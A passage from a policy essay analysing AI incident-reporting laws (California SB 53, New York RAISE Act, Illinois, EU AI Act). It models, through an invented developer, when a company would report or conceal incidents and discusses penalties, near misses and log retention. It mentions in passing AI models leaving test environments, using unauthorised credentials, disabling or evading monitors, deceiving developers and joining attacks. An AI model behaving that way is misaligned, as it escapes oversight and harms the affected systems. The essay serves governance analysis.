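| California (SB 53) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | "Discovering", which the Act does not define | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 years, redacted passages only | Secret, apart from anonymised yearly reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None |
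| New York (RAISE Act) | Same four kinds | Developer's own determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | None |
| Illinois | Same four kinds | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 | As in California, plus audit reports | As in California, plus redacted audits | As in New York | None |
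| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, 5 years for incidents and 10 for evaluations | Mostly confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act |

In the United States, general laws on fraud and false statements can add criminal liability to any of these duties, as they did for General Motors, Toyota and Cruise.

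Comparing the deadlines is of little use without also comparing when they start. A carmaker has five working days to report, but the report can come 20 months late if the company counts from a committee's vote, as General Motors did. A device maker's 30 days start as soon as any employee learns of the event.

### Raw data or incidents the company has judged

A carmaker's early-warning report includes every written injury claim that blames a defect, even if the company thinks the claim is baseless. An AI developer reports deception by a model only after concluding that it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so someone at the developer has to make a difficult judgement with money at stake. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to have procedures that can distinguish a technical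 bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72 hours. That is sensible advice, but an incident that someone classifies as a bug never reaches the state, and the company can usually defend the choice as honest.

Reporting raw data avoids the need for judgement, but NHTSA found bare counts of complaints nearly useless. AI regulators would also have trouble interpreting counts, because if 700 agents joined one attack, a developer could report it as one event or 700.

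A workable version would probably list specific technical events, such as a model leaving its test environment, using credentials nobody gave it or switching off a monitor, and require a short description of each one that occurs. Engineers can usually establish whether such an event happened without first agreeing on how dangerous it was.

### Harm and near misses

New York's legislature wrote in the RAISE Act's findings that incident reports would help the government monitor dangers as advanced capabilities emerge. But under the State Senate's text of the act, three of the four kinds of incident are reportable only after harm has occurred.

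A reporting duty triggered by harm works tolerably when the fault often causes harm. If one stuck accelerator in five injures somebody, the regulator will soon hear about the fault. But if only one AI breakout in a hundred injures anyone, an average of 99 harmless breakouts would happen before the first reportable one, and the developer could lawfully leave all 99 unreported.

The best model for fixing this is the medical-device rule, which also covers malfunctions that harmed no one but could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. A similar test would have covered an intrusion by models with strong hacking abilities, at least if the state accepted that the next intrusion could well hit a hospital. Applying the test would still require judgement, but on a narrower question than whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

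NHTSA rejected near-miss reports on self-driving cars because of the burden on companies. That objection is weaker for AI, because only a handful of developers would be reporting, and their own engineers would already have investigated the events. New York may be able to act before California, because its office can write rules, while Cal OES, as DWT points out, has no such broad power. However, a rule could not easily change a definition the legislature put in the Act, so New York could more safely ask for near-miss reports through its power to consider additional reporting.

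### Evidence outside the company

Carmakers and medical device makers that conceal a safety problem could be exposed by dozens of people they do not control. A car crash leaves a wreck, a police report and often a lawsuit, and a hospital knows when an infusion pump has stopped.

Hugging Face also noticed that something had attacked it. But if a model disables its monitor inside a developer's own network, there is no victim, and the only evidence is in the developer's logs.

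Deception is the only category in the state laws that can require a report before any harm occurs, and it is also the one outsiders are least able to detect. All seven of the 2026 incidents compared in the previous section affected someone else's systems. Purely internal incidents may be rarer, or the public may not hear of them.

### When reporting pays

Consider a company that cares only about money and has found something reportable. It will report if

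**chance of detection × penalty > cost of reporting**

Suppose an invented developer, Halden, has annual turnover of $40 billion. Its engineers find that a new model has been evading its monitors. Reporting this would delay the release and cost Halden $100 million. If Halden keeps quiet, it releases the model on time and avoids that loss, even if the truth comes out later.

| Penalty if the state or the EU finds out | Amount | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection exceeds |
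|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Three violations in each of the three states | $17 million | No chance is high enough |
| A fine at NHTSA's cap for a related series | $139 million | 72% |
| An EU fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 8.3% |

A single $1 million penalty would not deter Halden from concealment even if detection were certain, because concealment would save it $100 million. The 3% fine, at $1.2 billion, would be enough if the chance of detection were above about 8% ($100 million divided by $1.2 billion).

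Penalizing several violations instead of one adds only limited deterrence. A company that hid an incident might well commit three violations by failing to report, making a misleading statement and ignoring its own framework. That would cost it at most $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, where later violations cost up to $3 million each. Even if detection were certain, reporting would be cheaper for Halden only if concealment involved more than 100 violations in California, or 35 in New York.

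New York's earlier penalty figures of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one would have reduced that number to five. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) cites reports that Governor Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, which would have made the number the same as California's.

Daily penalties matter only if the rate is high. At NHTSA's rate of $27,874 a day, the penalty for one missing report would take almost ten years to reach $100 million, compared with 100 days at $1 million a day.

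The calculation also overstates how strongly the EU penalty deters concealment, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and a company will base its decision on the fine it expects. If Halden thinks the Commission would settle for $120 million, a tenth of the maximum, reporting saves money only if the chance of detection is above 83%.

Reporting may cost much less than $100 million. Cal OES cannot stop a release and must keep the report secret, so reporting a minor incident might cost Halden only $500,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time. A $1 million penalty would then make reporting cheaper than hiding the incident if the chance of detection exceeded 50%. Small penalties can therefore get companies to report incidents they have little reason to hide, but they fail for incidents a company badly wants to hide, which are likely to include the most serious.

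The state laws exempt smaller frontier developers from penalties, so their expected penalty is zero however likely detection is. The same is true for developers of models below the computing threshold, who in California are "encouraged, but not required" to report, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

### Permits, lawsuits and prison

Losing permission to operate can change the result more than a fine can. If the exposure of Halden's secret kept its models off the market for a month, it would lose about $3.3 billion in sales. If a third of that would have been profit, the loss would be about $1.1 billion, close to the maximum EU fine. Reporting would then be less expensive than concealment whenever the chance of detection was above 9%. Cruise faced this kind of risk because it needed permits to operate. The three state AI laws contain no equivalent, and the EU may not be able to withdraw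 a model because of a missing incident report.

Lawsuits affect both sides of the condition. Concealment can increase damages, because more people are harmed while the company stays silent and juries may punish it for that silence. But a report can also help people sue. If reporting raised Halden's expected legal bills by $50 million, the total cost of reporting would be $150 million, and the chance of detection needed under a 3% fine would rise from about 8% to 12.5%. This is the best argument for keeping reports confidential, although confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing what a company has left out.

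Criminal liability works differently because it falls on individuals, whose financial interests differ from the company's. A manager at Halden gains little personally from the $100 million. She may still not want to delay a release she has worked on for a year, but even a small risk of prison would weigh heavily against that. A device executive can face up to a year in prison without proof of intent. None of the AI laws makes it a crime to fail to report, so managers at AI developers mainly risk their jobs and reputations, and someone who reports against the company's wishes may risk those too.

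The condition does not cover companies that do not deliberately conceal anything, such as General Motors in 2005, when its engineers did not see stalling as a safety problem. A company can also value its reputation with regulators or want to do the right thing, so penalties matter most for companies with neither motive.

### The incentive not to investigate

A company can avoid penalties for hiding results by having no results, and heavier penalties give it more reason to do so. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem in an economic model.

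Each firm in the model sells a different product. At first, firms and customers know only how likely each level of harm from a product is. A firm can pay for tests that reveal the true level, and the cost of testing varies between firms. Customers buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. They cannot tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something. In the basic version, firms pay no compensation for harm, and the government does not regulate how much they test.

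A firm that must disclose its test results gains from testing only because it can set a better price once everyone knows the harm. Under voluntary disclosure, it can also publish good results and withhold bad ones. Withholding works because some silent firms do not know the harm, so customers cannot assume the worst about all of them.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A product causes either $2 or $6 of harm per unit, with equal probability, and costs nothing to make. Nobody buys when price plus expected harm reaches $10, and each dollar below that brings in a million buyers. Nine firms in ten are able to test. Each firm charges whatever price earns it most, which gives these profits before the cost of testing:

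| Rule | After a good result | After a bad result | Without a test | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose | $16 million | $4 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| May stay silent | $16 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $5.6 million |

The figures for voluntary disclosure assume that every firm able to test does so. Silence then looks suspicious and hurts even firms that never tested, which gives firms more reason to test. Firms would run a test costing $1.1 million only if they were allowed to stay silent about the result.

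Whether society gains depends on the price of that test. At $1.1 million, voluntary disclosure is better by about $240,000 per product, because customers learn about more of the safe products. At $3 million, firms still test under voluntary disclosure, but the tests cost more than the information is worth, and the mandatory rule is better by about $1.5 million. Polinsky and Shavell also find in general that either rule can be better, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

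The result still holds if firms are liable only for harm caused by carelessness, because they take enough care to avoid paying. If firms must compensate customers for all harm, the two disclosure rules become equivalent, because customers no longer need to worry about the risk.

The model fits AI incidents only partly. Its firms disclose to customers, while an AI developer reports to an agency that keeps the report secret. Voluntary disclosure is beneficial in the model because buyers learn good news, but an incident report never contains any. The people harmed in the model are customers who can refuse to buy, but Hugging Face was not acting as a customer when AI models attacked it. The model also doesn't let firms use test results to make products safer, which is the main reason anyone wants AI developers to test, so it understates the harm of discouraging tests.

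The incentive carries over easily. Suppose Halden is considering a test with a one-in-ten chance of revealing something reportable. If it expects to obey the law, running the test has an expected cost of $10 million on top of the cost of the test itself. If the only penalty for hiding the result is $1 million, Halden can run the test, hide any bad result and expect to lose at most $100,000. A weak penalty therefore leaves Halden willing to run the test but not to report a bad result, while a strong penalty by itself may make Halden unwilling to run the test.

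It is unclear how much testing would disappear. Developers have commercial reasons to measure what their models can do, and customers may insist on seeing security tests. Tests for whether a model deceives its developer contribute less directly to sales, so they are probably most at risk of being dropped.

### Can the law make companies look?

A "should have known" standard directly discourages companies from staying ignorant, because it punishes ignorance that a careful company would have avoided. It works well for consumer products, where a careful company reads its complaints. For frontier models, there is much less agreement on which tests a careful developer would run, so a regulator would struggle to prove what a skipped test would have found. The standard is more useful once a developer has noticed irregular activity, as OpenAI had in May 2026, because failing to follow it up is then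 much harder to defend. New York and Illinois don't use this standard and count only facts the developer actually learned. The EU comes closer, since it can fine negligence.

Required monitoring removes a company's choice about whether to look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can. A regulator can only require the tests it has thought of. In their examples, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke.

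Under the three states' AI laws, large developers write their own frameworks, so they choose how hard to look for faults. The EU Code requires developers to watch outside sources, which makes it harder for a developer to ignore what others have found but does little about faults that only the developer could find.

Illinois also requires audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one, to find and fix problems early. This raises the disclosure problem again, because discovering an unreported incident would start the 72-hour deadline, and a developer worried about that might prefer to skip the trial audit. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a private auditor cannot establish whether a firm is hiding knowledge, but that the state can, because it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. Illinois's auditors have more access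 than this model assumes, since they have a legal right to see relevant materials, but they cannot compel testimony.

Raw-data reports stop a company from explaining away what it has received, but the company can still arrange to receive less. An AI developer, for instance, can set its monitor to raise fewer alerts. Because a developer with a poor monitor could look safer than one with a good monitor, alert counts would be meaningful only if the law also set a minimum level of monitoring.

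### How record retention raises the chance of detection

Keeping records affects the chance of detection, though it does not make a company run tests. The chance of detection is the probability that somebody starts asking questions multiplied by the probability that they can then prove what the company knew.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee or a victim prompts an investigation of Halden. Investigators have a 90% chance of proving that Halden hid the incident if they have complete logs, and a 20% chance if they have none. The overall chance of detection is therefore 27% with logs and 6% without. Under a 3% fine, reporting is in Halden's financial interest only if the chance of detection is above about 8%, so the same fine leads Halden to report when there are complete logs but not when there are none.

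AI evidence is particularly easy to lose because a company can let an automatic deletion schedule erase it without deliberately destroying anything.

A retention duty makes that deletion itself a violation. If the law required six months of logs and investigators find none, they do not have to prove what the logs contained. General obstruction laws also punish destroying evidence, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent to hinder an investigation, which is difficult when software deleted the files on schedule.

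The penalty for deleting logs has to be large, or companies will choose deletion as the cheaper offence. If Halden deletes its logs, its expected fine for concealment falls from $324 million to $72 million, less than the $100 million cost of reporting. If investigators always notice missing logs when they come, the fine for deletion would have to exceed about $93 million to make concealment cost more than reporting. A $1 million fine would add only $300,000 to the expected cost.

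The state laws are much weaker on record-keeping. They cover few records, and their lists of violations that carry a civil penalty do not include failing to keep them. In the EU, the retention periods are in the voluntary Code, so a developer that deletes its logs breaks a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would have to connect the deletion to a duty in the Act. It could rely on Article 55, which requires developers to "document" serious incidents. But a developer that truthfully says the logs no longer exist might avoid the fines for misleading the Commission.

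Logs of everything a model does take up storage and can contain users' private information, and a duty to keep whatever logs exist gives a developer some reason to record less. A law could limit these problems by naming the logs to keep, such as monitor alerts, changes to safeguards and the actions of agents during tests, and by requiring developers to create them. The retention period could be fairly short for routine logs and longer for anything connected with a suspected incident. The seven incidents of 2026 all came to light within about four months, so even a one-year rule would have preserved the evidence. An incident that a company hid could take much longer to come to light.
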